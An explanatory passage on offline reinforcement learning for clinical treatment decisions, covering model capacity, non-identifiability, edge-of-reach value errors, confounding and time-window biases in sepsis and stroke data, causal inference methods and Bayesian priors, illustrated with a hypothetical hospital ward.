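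For longer treatments, the bias could work against patients. Suppose the ward's charts end when patients recover and leave, while the sickest patients stay for weeks. If the program treats the end of a chart as unknown, its pessimism will lead it to favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. The ward can avoid this by recording discharge as a success with a known value. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with the user's aims, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

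## What increasing model capacity fixes, and what it costs

Larger reward models gave better policies in some of the experiments above, and developers can also enlarge dynamics models, value functions and policies. If a developer adds functions to a model class and removes none, the misspecification error, which is the gap between the best model in the class and the truth, can shrink but never grow. For the rise in blood pressure on the ward, adding a squared term to the straight line cuts this error from 0.0044 to zero. But the program still has to find the best model using only the charts.

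### From a wrong answer to an undetermined one

In the single-dose example, the straight line fitted to doses of 0, 1 and 2 units leads the program to recommend 4 units, which has no benefit. The true benefit of a dose a is 4a − a². A quadratic has three coefficients, and the three logged averages determine them exactly, so the fitted curve is right at every dose and the program recommends 2 units, the best dose. The charts already contained enough information to find this dose, but a straight line could not represent the curve.

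The ward has no way of knowing that a quadratic is enough. A developer who wants to be safe might allow a cubic as well:

predicted benefit = 4a − a² + c × a(a − 1)(a − 2).

The new term is zero at 0, 1 and 2 units, so the curve fits the log perfectly for any value of c. The true value of c is 0. The prediction is 3 + 6c at 3 units and 24c at 4 units.

| c | Predicted benefit of 2 units | Of 3 units | Of 4 units | Recommended dose |
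|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 0 | −12 | 2 |
| 0 (the truth) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |

The recommendation changes at c = 1/6, where all three doses have a predicted benefit of 4. The class contains the truth, so the misspecification error is zero, but the program may still recommend the worthless dose. The problem is again non-identifiability, so more charts at 0, 1 and 2 units would not help.

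Fitting software still returns a value of c. One common rule is to choose the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. If the developer measures doses from zero, this rule gives c = −0.79, and the program recommends 2 units. If the developer measures them as deviations from 2 units, the rule gives c = 0.21, and the program recommends 4 units, with a predicted benefit of 5.1. Both versions can express the same curves and fit the charts perfectly, so the recommended dose depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. By setting a prior on c, the developer would at least be choosing between the curves deliberately.

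With a few records at 4 units, the program would almost certainly choose the right dose. Suppose individual benefits vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2, and the ward knows the averages at the other three doses precisely. The program then picks the wrong dose only if the average benefit in the new records exceeds 4. The chance of this is about 2% with one record and about 1 in 30,000 with four. Such records would not help the straight-line model.

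| Model class | Log with doses 0, 1 and 2 | Same log plus 1% at dose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Recommends 4 | Recommends 4 |
| Quadratic | Recommends 2 | Recommends 2 |
| Cubic | Undetermined | Recommends 2 |

If the developer then adds a fourth-power term, a multiple of a(a − 1)(a − 2)(a − 4), the log no longer determines the prediction at 3 units. Fitting a unique polynomial requires at least as many different doses in the log as the polynomial has coefficients. A developer who keeps adding terms to avoid misspecification therefore needs a log with more and more different doses.

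### What each extra parameter costs in data

Even when the log determines every coefficient, random variation between patients makes the estimates imprecise. If a formula with d coefficients is fitted by least squares to N records with noise variance σ², the squared error due to estimation, averaged over the logged situations, is σ²d/N. For Gaussian noise, dividing by 2σ² turns this into a Kullback-Leibler divergence of d/(2N). If the prior is flat, models drawn from the posterior vary around the fitted one by the same amount, which adds another d/(2N) and brings the posterior information loss to d/N.

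Theorem 2 of Fellows and colleagues extends this rate to smooth nonlinear models, including many neural networks. It states that, for a sufficiently large N,

expected regret ≤ 2R × √(1 − exp(−C × d/((1 − γ)N))),

where R is again the largest possible regret and C an unknown constant. The theorem assumes realizability and a log that matches the policy, so the bound shows the price of estimation alone. With C = 1, as in the least-squares calculation, it implies the following requirements.

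| Parameters | Records before the bound falls below R, γ = 0.9 | Same, γ = 0.99 | Records for a bound of 10% of R, γ = 0.9 | Same, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 3,500 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 350,000 | 4 million | 40 million |
| 100,000 | 3.5 million | 35 million | 400 million | 4 billion |

With 5,000 charts of 72 hours each, the ward would have 360,000 records. If γ = 0.99, the bound would not rule out anything for a model with much more than 1,000 parameters.

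As the number of records N grows, the bound follows an S-shaped curve, with a plateau, a sudden fall and a long tail. Adding parameters or raising γ lengthens the plateau. Fellows and colleagues interpret the plateau as the stage at which the data cannot yet outweigh the prior. However, the curve shows the bound rather than measured regret, and the theorem holds only for large N, so it may not apply on the plateau. A program with a good prior or an easy task could do well long before the bound falls. In the tail, the formula falls only as 1/√N, not exponentially as Fellows and colleagues describe, so halving the bound takes four times as many records.

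For the rise in blood pressure, the straight line has two coefficients and a misspecification error of 0.0044, while the quadratic has three coefficients and no misspecification error. If the log matches the policy, their information losses with N records are 2/N + 0.0044 and 3/N, respectively. The quadratic therefore predicts better on average once N exceeds 225. With fewer records, the straight line predicts better on average, even though it is misspecified.

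The penalty for increasing capacity may be larger when the model class is wrong, because the proof for misspecified models has d² in place of d. If the class contains the true model, the curvature of the log-likelihood equals the variance of its gradient, so the two cancel in the proof and leave d. This equality fails under misspecification, so Fellows and colleagues use a looser bound.

#### Why a large network may need less data than its size suggests

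A neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units has 65,536 weights between those layers alone. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the bound would require about 23 million records before it ruled out anything. Yet offline methods routinely use networks of this size to learn good policies for simulated robots from about a million records, so the raw parameter count must overstate the difficulty.

Many parameters are redundant. If a developer writes the straight line as

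predicted rise = b₀ + b₁ × dose + b₂ × dose,

the formula has three parameters, but predictions depend only on b₀ and the sum b₁ + b₂. The data cannot separate b₁ from b₂, and nobody needs them to. The effective dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which the parameters can change the predictions, is 2. Fellows and colleagues expect the effective dimension to set the length of the plateau, and note that it may be much lower than d. They add that developers usually can't find out what it is in advance. Redundancy also strains the theorem itself, which assumes a finite number of best parameter settings, whereas here infinitely many are equally good.

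Effective dimension also depends on which predictions we consider. At the logged doses, changing the coefficient c in the cubic has no effect on the fit, so c is as redundant as the split between b₁ and b₂. At 4 units, however, c determines the whole prediction. A large network can therefore have a low effective dimension on the charts and still leave the consequences of a new policy undetermined.

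### When better dynamics lead to worse policies

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the expectation that a more accurate dynamics model improves the policy if nothing else changes. They replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, which corresponds to unlimited capacity and data for the dynamics model. They used three simulated robots with three logs each, and six random seeds per experiment. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. MOBILE is a leading method that penalises uncertain predictions, and RAVL is their own proposal.

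| Robot and log | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine logs. The same result applies to other methods that penalise uncertainty about the dynamics, because with no uncertainty all their penalties become zero and the methods become identical.

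The failure comes from how these methods use the model. To stop errors from building up, they simulate only a few steps at a time from logged states, then train a value function on those steps. Suppose the ward's program simulates four hours at a time, no logged pressure is above 90 mmHg, and pressure can rise by at most 10 mmHg an hour. A simulated patient can then reach 125 mmHg only at the end of the fourth hour, when the simulation stops. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach.

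The program updates a state's value only when a simulated step starts there. No step starts at 125 mmHg, so the network's estimate for that state is never directly corrected, but the program still uses it to calculate the value of the state an hour earlier. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of at most 1 per hour, no true value can exceed 10. If the estimate is 30, the calculated values for the three preceding hours are at least 27, 24.3 and 21.9. The policy then favours doses that push patients towards a dangerous pressure. Because the network gives similar states similar values, raising the values of nearby states can also raise the original estimate, so the values can keep growing.

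Two pieces of evidence support this explanation. On the benchmark, the learned values implied rewards of around 100 million per step, but the rewards in the simulated data stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also built a simple task in which an agent moves around a plane with known dynamics. The task lasted 30 steps, but the agent trained on simulations of 10, and it learned to ignore the reward and head for an edge-of-reach state. Supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem.

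RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, which reduces the estimated value of states where the functions disagree. It worked with both the learned and the true dynamics. Sims and colleagues argue that the older methods were protected by accident, because uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be high in the same remote states.

The experiment changed only the dynamics and kept the simulations short. A developer with a near-perfect model could simulate whole episodes, which would remove the edge. In practice, it is difficult to choose a longer simulation length from logged data alone, and a model that is only somewhat better would still accumulate errors. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models for these benchmarks were already very accurate. On the ward, both problems could occur together. Improving the dynamics model could then remove the penalty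 that had been hiding the fault in the value function.

### Experiments with better-trained models and more expressive policies

A better dynamics model did help in Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Penalization*. Their method, DOSER, uses the model to predict the next state after an action that is unusual in the log. It penalises the action if that state is also unusual or has a lower value than the state the best familiar action would lead to. Otherwise, it gives the action a bonus.

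To test how much the dynamics model's accuracy matters, Wang and colleagues replaced the model, trained for 100,000 steps, with copies saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps. On two half-cheetah logs, the less-trained models consistently produced worse policies. On one log, DOSER with a poorly trained model could do worse than a version that used no dynamics model and penalised all unusual actions equally. That version scored 58.8 on this log, compared with 63.0 for the full method.

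All three models had the same architecture, so the experiment varied training rather than capacity. It shows that using bad predictions can be worse than using none, but not that a larger network would predict better. The result is also compatible with the failure Sims and colleagues found, because DOSER mainly uses the dynamics model to look one step ahead. DOSER also has a separate detector that penalizes unusual actions, and this penalty does not disappear as the dynamics model improves.

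A policy model that is too simple can favour actions that appear nowhere in the data. Suppose half of the doctors give a certain kind of patient no drug and the other half give 2 units. A policy model with a single peak, fitted to these choices, will centre on 1 unit, which no doctor gave. More expressive models, such as diffusion and flow models, can represent both choices. They generate an action by gradually transforming random noise. Espinosa-Dice, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models*, train such a policy to work with either few or many transformation steps. They report better overall performance than ten other methods on a range of tasks.

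Their policy also improves when it uses more computation to choose each action, either by taking more steps to generate an action or by generating several and picking the one with the highest learned value. This can make up for less computation in training. But picking the highest-valued candidate also favors actions whose values are overestimated. If the value function resembles the straight line for benefit, generating more candidate doses makes the program more likely to pick 4 units. An expressive policy represents the doctors' choices more accurately, but it adds no information about doses they never gave.

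The benefit of capacity also depends on the data set. *RvS*, a 2021 study by Emmons and colleagues, found that a simple two-layer network trained by supervised learning could compete with much more complex offline methods. The network's success depended on choosing its capacity and regularisation carefully.

### Better representation or wider data

The benchmark scores collected by Sims and colleagues show how much performance depends on the log. They compare eight methods, from plain imitation to RAVL, on a log of random actions and on a "medium" log from a partly trained policy. On all three robots, the worst method on the medium log scored higher than the best method on the random one. For the walker, those scores were 70.9 on the medium log and 17.9 on the random log. The medium log is better mainly because it contains more competent behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect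 of variety. Still, none of the eight methods could make up for situations that the random log rarely contained.

Fellows and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of data. They collected logs with varied behaviour and added records while keeping the dynamics model's settings fixed. For the half-cheetah, predictions of the policy's return were unreliable with small logs but close to the actual returns with larger ones. For the hopper, the predictions remained very uncertain even with more records.

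The largest systems usually increase capacity and data together. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned a dynamics model from recorded Minecraft play and then trained a policy inside it. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it using only logged data. The model needed only a small amount of data with recorded actions to learn their effects, and it could learn most of the rest from video without them. An expressive model made it possible to use this video, but the video also showed far more situations than the recordings with actions. We therefore can't infer from this result how much a larger model would achieve with a narrow log.

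In the ward example, a developer can often tell which remedy is needed by enlarging the model class while keeping the log fixed. Moving from the straight line to the quadratic improves the fit to the charts, including those held back from training, so the gain comes from better representation. Moving from the quadratic to the cubic leaves the fit unchanged, but the recommended dose now depends on c. A still larger model would not help then, and the ward needs records at other doses or knowledge from outside the charts. The comparison can mislead if the charts omit a relevant variable, as in the example of sensitive and resistant patients.

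## Errors that more capacity cannot remove: missing variables and wrong timing in medical data

A larger model class can combine its inputs in more ways, but it cannot supply an input that nobody recorded or restore the order of events once grouping the records has scrambled it. Even a model that fits such data perfectly will then estimate the wrong quantity. This is structural misspecification, a fault in the model's inputs rather than in the formulas it can express. Medical records are prone to it because doctors act on what they see at the bedside, and the charts contain only part of that.

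### A helpful drug that appears harmful

Suppose the ward has a standard drug and a stronger one, and half of its patients are severely ill. The doctors can tell who is severely ill, but they do not record it. They give the stronger drug to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones.

| Survival | Mild patients | Severe patients | Average in the charts | If every patient received the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
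| Standard drug | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Stronger drug | 95% | 60% | 63.5% | 77.5% |

The stronger drug helps both groups. Its average in the charts is low because nine in ten of the patients who received it were severely ill. As with the unrecorded drug sensitivity earlier, a flexible model matches these averages exactly, and collecting more charts from the same doctors does not expose the error. The program therefore gives everyone the standard drug and predicts that 85% will survive, but only 65% do. Under the doctors' own choices, 74.25% survived, so the new policy lowers survival by about 9 percentage points while appearing to raise it by about 11.

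Severity is a confounder here, meaning it affects both the treatment choice and the outcome. Extra capacity helps only if the chart contains information about severity. For example, a network given all the earlier laboratory results may be able to infer part of what the doctors saw.

### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best combination is uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a reinforcement learning system to choose the combination. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system analysed the records of 96,000 US intensive care patients.

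Hospitals record measurements and treatments at irregular times, while most reinforcement learning methods expect regular steps. The AI Clinician divided each stay into 4-hour windows. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, credit it with making that choice standard, and 10 of the 13 sepsis studies they list used only 4-hour windows.

Doubts about learning treatments from such records date back to when the AI Clinician was introduced. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined the problem of evaluation, and its co-authors included Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team. A few months after the AI Clinician appeared, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and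 colleagues, 2019) questioned its results. One objection, as Sun and Tang summarise it, was that 4-hour windows may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied with further details of their method and maintained that it could produce useful recommendations.

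### Actions that appear to come before their causes

Averaging over time windows can also make cause and effect look reversed. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 75 mmHg from 8:00 until noon and then drops to 45. At 13:00 the doctor starts a vasopressor, which raises the pressure by 32 mmHg to 77, where it stays. With 4-hour windows, the average falls from 75 before noon to 69 in the window when the drug is started, then rises to 77 in the next. The drop to 45 is no longer visible, because 69 is inside the safe range of 65 to 85.

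What the program learns about the drug depends on how the developer pairs states with actions.

| Pairing | Recorded state | Next recorded state | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and action from the same 4-hour window | 69 | 77 | +8 |
| State from the 4-hour window before the action | 75 | 69 | −6 |
| State from the 1-hour window before the action | 45 | 77 | +32 |

The first pairing suffers from look-ahead bias. Three quarters of the recorded "state" comes from after the doctor started the drug, so the data pair the doctor's decision with a state that the drug had already changed. In use, the program would have to decide while the monitor showed 45, not 69. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, npj Digital Medicine, May 2026) examines this misalignment in sepsis treatment. The recommended remedy is the second pairing, which takes the state only from the window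 before the action.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, accept that this removes the look-ahead bias but warn that it can create another error. If the crisis and the doctor's response fall in the same window, the crisis becomes part of the "next state" and looks like a result of the treatment. That is why the drug appears to lower the pressure in the second row of the table. One-hour windows avoid the error only because this doctor took an hour to respond. If the doctor had acted after ten minutes, one-hour windows would have produced the same error.

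Frost and colleagues measured how common this is in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They found about 41,000 cases in which a glucose reading outside the target range preceded a matching change in the insulin rate. Grouping the records into 1-hour windows reversed the order in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. The rate is this high because the doctors acted quickly, with a median response to high glucose of 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same 1-hour window about 77% of the time and the same 4-hour window about 94% of the time, if the first is equally likely to occur at any minute.

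Records alone cannot show how such errors affect patients, so Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They had a competent but imperfect program treat virtual patients, making decisions 10 minutes to 2 hours apart, and logged 10 million steps. They then trained three offline algorithms on the original log and on resampled versions of it.

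When trained on the original log, the two algorithms that try to improve on the recorded decisions did substantially better than the program that produced the data. When trained on 4-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than that program, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original log. Frost and colleagues then evaluated the policies on the same windowed records used to train them, as an offline developer would, and the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times too high.

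The simulation may exaggerate the damage. Its patients have few recorded variables, and the time between decisions is random, whereas real doctors return sooner to patients who are deteriorating. Frost and colleagues also did not test methods that learn a dynamics model. Still, every version of the log was made from the same underlying events, so the losses must come from the resampling.

Their remedy is to keep the real times and use a semi-Markov decision process, in which each decision has its own duration. A program with a discount factor of 0.99 per hour then multiplies the value of the next decision by 0.99 if it comes an hour later and by 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, if it comes four hours later. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* explains how to make this change in nearly any offline method that estimates values. But when Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare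 studies, they found that 43 used resampled data and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Sun and Tang tested whether the conventional 4-hour step matters for sepsis. They prepared data from 18,377 intensive-care stays with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and used the same training procedure on each version. Each state came from the window before the action, as in the second pairing above. An action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, so an estimated value can be read as a survival percentage.

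A policy that acts every hour and one that acts every eight hours would normally be tested on different data, so Sun and Tang evaluated every policy on all four versions of the test records. To test a 4-hour policy on 1-hour records, for example, they repeated each chosen action for four steps. The learning algorithm allowed only treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give in similar states. The table shows the results when the program estimated this likelihood from the most similar recorded cases. The value of the doctors' own policy was 94.09.

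| Test records | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour steps | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6* | 93.3 |
| 2-hour steps | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4* | 91.8 |
| 4-hour steps | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| 8-hour steps | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

\* Too few records effectively contributed to the estimate to meet Sun and Tang's own threshold.

Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies performed best and most stably overall. But the differences are small, and most of the 95% intervals overlap. Only one of the 16 intervals lies entirely above the doctors' value, with a lower bound of 94.12. When a neural network estimated the doctors' habits instead, the pattern changed, and a 4-hour policy scored highest on the 8-hour records.

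These results give no reason to prefer four hours by default, but they do not show that four hours is harmful. They may understate the difference, because all the estimates come from hospital records. If severity affected both the doctors' choices and survival in ways the records do not capture, the estimates for every policy in the table would have the same bias. Sun and Tang add that the learned policies chose treatments very differently from the doctors, which may limit their use in practice.

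### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

A study of stroke patients shows how confounding can look like improvement. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used records of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals to learn which drugs to prescribe to prevent further blood clots. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 to 6. A one-point change, the smallest that matters clinically, corresponds to 0.167 in reward.

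With a standard reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A researcher could have reported this gain as a clear success, although it is only 6% of a clinically meaningful change.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, he trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, then subtracted the prediction from the actual result. The predictions alone explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. After this correction and a similar one for early deterioration, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). For disability after one year, the apparent gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

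| Outcome | Reward | Apparent gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Standard | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Three months | With penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three months | Both parts corrected for condition on arrival | 0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One year | Standard | 0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One year | Corrected for condition on arrival | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Subtracting a prediction that depends only on a patient's condition on arrival cannot change the true difference between two fixed policies, because it subtracts the same average amount from both. The fall in the estimated difference therefore means either that the first estimates were wrong or that training on a different reward produced a different policy. Much of the relevant information was on record, and a value function that used it properly might have needed no correction. Part of the problem may therefore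 be a poor fit rather than a hidden variable.

The correction can also remove real benefit. Suppose the ward starts recording severity, and average survival under the doctors is 90.5% for mild patients and 58% for severe ones. If the ward subtracts the matching average from each patient's result, the stronger drug goes from looking 21.5 points worse than the standard one to 4.5 points better, but the true gain is 12.5 points. Double machine learning, the full method, also subtracts the expected treatment from the actual one, and in this example it recovers the 12.5 points exactly. Rhee left out this second subtraction because it was numerically unstable with nearly all patients receiving a statin.

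He estimates that the correction removed at most 27% of any true benefit. Even if it had removed as much as in the ward example, the gain of 0.0033 left after the main correction would mean a true gain of about 0.009, still less than 6% of a clinically meaningful change. Two analyses without reinforcement learning also found little or no benefit. It is therefore more certain that this policy offers no worthwhile improvement than exactly why it first appeared to offer one. This conclusion applies to hospitals that already followed treatment guidelines closely, where there was little left to improve.

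### What causal methods can recover

Researchers in causal inference have long studied how to estimate the effect of a treatment that wasn't randomly assigned. If the charts record every confounder, the ward can compare the drugs within groups of similar patients and average the results over the groups. With severity recorded, this gives 77.5% for the stronger drug and 65% for the standard one. If an important confounder is missing, the ward needs a different method, which relies on different assumptions.

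A proxy is a recorded variable that is correlated with the hidden one. Suppose raised blood lactate appears in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, regardless of treatment. Comparing patients with similar lactate levels gives survival estimates of 66% for the stronger drug and 82% for the standard one, so the program still chooses the wrong drug. But if the ward knows the 80% and 20% rates, it can work out how many patients in each group were severe and recover the true survival rates exactly.

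Hospitals rarely know such error rates. Proximal learning uses a second proxy instead. One proxy must not directly affect the outcome, the treatment must not affect the other, and both must vary enough with the hidden variable. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses this approach to compute the rewards a planner needs when the logged decisions relied on information the planner lacks. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports its own experiment on learning from decisions that depended on a hidden confounder, with drug dosing as the motivating case. A policy that adjusted for proxies kept a high reward as the confounding grew stronger, while a standard policy got worse. Researchers who design such an experiment know that their proxies track the hidden variable, but a hospital cannot confirm this from its charts and has to argue for it on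 medical grounds.

An **instrument** is something that changes which treatment patients receive but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose two doctors work alternate weeks, and patients arrive regardless of who is on duty. The first prescribes as described above, while the second gives the stronger drug to 30% of mild patients instead of 10%. In the second doctor's weeks, 60% of all patients receive the stronger drug instead of 50%, and survival is 74.75% instead of 74.25%. Dividing the 0.5-point difference in survival by the extra 10% of patients gives a benefit of 5 points. This is correct for mild patients, but it does not measure the benefit for severe patients, which is 20 points.

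The ward would need about 60,000 patients per doctor to distinguish that half-point from chance. If the second doctor's care also lowered survival by 1 point for reasons unrelated to the drug, the same calculation would make the drug appear to lower survival by 5 points. Rhee tried an instrument in the stroke study and rejected it because it failed this requirement.

**Bounds.** A researcher can also calculate how much difference the hidden variable could make without measuring it. In the ward's charts, half of the patients received the stronger drug, and 63.5% of them survived. If everyone had received it, survival could have been anywhere from about 32% to 82%, because nobody knows how it would have affected the other half. For the standard drug, the range is about 43% to 93%. These ranges require no assumption about why doctors chose each drug, but they overlap too much to show which drug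 is better.

Narrower bounds require a limit on how strong the confounding can be. The E-value instead gives the strength that a hidden confounder would need to explain a result away. In the charts, patients on the stronger drug die 2.4 times as often, which gives an E-value of 4.3. A hidden factor could account for the whole difference if it were 4.3 times as common among patients on the stronger drug and multiplied the risk of death by 4.3. Severe illness exceeds both thresholds, since it is nine times as common in that group and multiplies the risk of death by at least six, although a researcher might consider even a factor of 4.3 implausibly strong.

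Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.4 for an apparent gain of 0.0101, but the gain then largely disappeared. He explains that the E-value addresses hidden influences on treatment and outcome rather than recorded severity that enters through the reward. His version also depends on the gain divided by its standard error, so a more precise estimate of the same gain would have produced a higher E-value. A high E-value computed this way therefore provides little reassurance.

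### Whether patients have been harmed

The evidence of danger comes almost entirely from past records and simulations. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, published from 2016 to 2026, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records and two used simulated patients. Three included trials with people, for type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, but none for sepsis. Neither Frost and colleagues nor Rhee report a patient harmed by a learned policy, but neither set out to find such cases, and so few policies are in use that there has been little opportunity for harm.

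Newer systems face the same difficulty. VentPilot, which appeared in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. After statistical weighting, patients whose care resembled its recommendations spent 5.0 more days alive and off the ventilator in one hospital's records and 3.1 more in another's. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, points out in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) that doctors may agree with the algorithm more often when a patient is easier to treat. The ward's harmful policy would also look beneficial in an unadjusted version of this comparison. Among patients whose doctors gave the standard drug, as the policy recommends, 85% survived, compared with 63.5% of the others.

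A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the policy's recommendations would remove the link between severity and treatment. It would also expose patients to the policy's mistakes, so the hospital would first need other reasons to think the policy was safe enough to try.

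## What priors can and cannot do

If the charts cannot show that a policy is safe enough to try, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as pharmacology or another hospital's records. Bayesian methods let a developer include this knowledge in the prior.

### From a prior to a policy that can adapt

Fellows and colleagues train a policy in four steps.

1. The developer chooses a parametric model of the dynamics and rewards, and a prior over its parameters.
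2. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the logged data to give the posterior.
3. The program draws one model from the posterior, simulates a course of decisions in it, and adjusts the policy to raise the return. It repeats this with newly drawn models, aiming for the highest return averaged over the posterior.
4. The hospital puts the policy into use. Its parameters no longer change, but its input is the whole history so far, so it can still react to what has happened.

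The policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. In training, it gets more reward if it can infer from early results which model it is in. A policy that achieves the highest possible average reward is called Bayes-optimal.

Suppose the ward treats a series of patients with either 2 or 4 units of the drug and uses the cubic model of benefit. The model predicts a benefit of 4 for 2 units and 24c for 4 units, where c is the coefficient that the log leaves undetermined. The prior assigns 80% probability to c = 0, the true value, and 20% to c = 0.5. The expected benefit of 4 units is then 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, so a policy for a single patient would choose 2 units.

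When 20 patients are treated one after another, the Bayes-optimal policy gives the first one 4 units. This lowers that patient's expected benefit by 1.6, but the result shows which value of c is right. If c is 0.5, each of the other 19 patients gains 8, so the expected gain from the test is 0.2 × 19 × 8 = 30.4. The test would be worthwhile on average even with only three patients. Since c is actually 0, the first patient gets no benefit and the other 19 receive the best dose. The prior determines whether the policy experiments on a patient in this way.

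### Ensembles with random priors

In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed randomised priors, a way of building an ensemble to approximate the posterior. Each member is the sum of two networks. One has random weights that never change, and training adjusts the other until the sum fits the data. Near the logged data, the trained network compensates for the random one, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere, differences between the random networks still make the predictions differ.

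Fellows and colleagues describe a simpler ensemble with no fixed random networks. For the simulated robots, they trained ten networks and kept the eight that best predicted held-out records.

On the ward, each member could draw its own c from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, keep it fixed, and fit the other coefficients. With enough records, the members would agree about doses of 0, 1 and 2 units, but their predictions for 4 units would have a standard deviation of 2.4, which comes entirely from the developer's choice of 0.1.

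If the members were straight lines instead, all trained on the same records, they would converge to the same line from any starting point and predict a benefit of 8.33 for 4 units. Adding a fixed random cubic term to each line would restore the standard deviation of 2.4, so a random prior can indicate uncertainty that the trainable class cannot represent. The average prediction would still be 8.33.

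A small ensemble can also miss a possibility. If models in which a dose is dangerous have 5% of the posterior probability, five independent draws will include none of them 77% of the time, and 100 draws will include none 0.6% of the time.

### When data correct a wrong prior

If the model class contains the truth, data can correct a wrong prior, but only where the log has relevant records. Suppose the developer centres the prior for c on 0.3. The benefits of 0, 1 and 2 units are known exactly, and individual results vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the posterior mean of c if the records at 4 units average a benefit of 0, which is the true value.

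| Prior for c | No records at 4 units | 1 record | 14 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| Mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.300 | 0.284 | 0.166 |

The program recommends 4 units whenever the posterior mean is above 1/6. One record is enough to correct the wider prior, while the narrower one takes 14.

Because the charts contain no records above 2 units, they are equally probable under every value of c. The posterior for c is therefore the same as the prior, provided c is independent of the other coefficients under the prior. This is true whether there are 300 charts or three million. For a single patient, the choice is 2 units if the prior mean is just below 1/6 and 4 units if it is just above, however wide the prior is.

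Developers cannot avoid this by choosing a prior that looks neutral. A very wide normal prior centred on zero for every coefficient gives the same answer as the fitting rule that picks the smallest coefficients. In the earlier example, that rule led to a recommended dose of either 2 or 4 units, depending on where the developer set the zero point for doses.

Fellows and colleagues warn that a strong, wrong prior can push regret to its maximum. They mean a prior concentrated on dynamics opposed to the real ones, which makes the policy seek low rewards. On the ward, a much milder mistake has the same result. A prior mean of 0.2 for c leads the program to recommend 4 units, and no dose from 0 to 4 has a lower true benefit.

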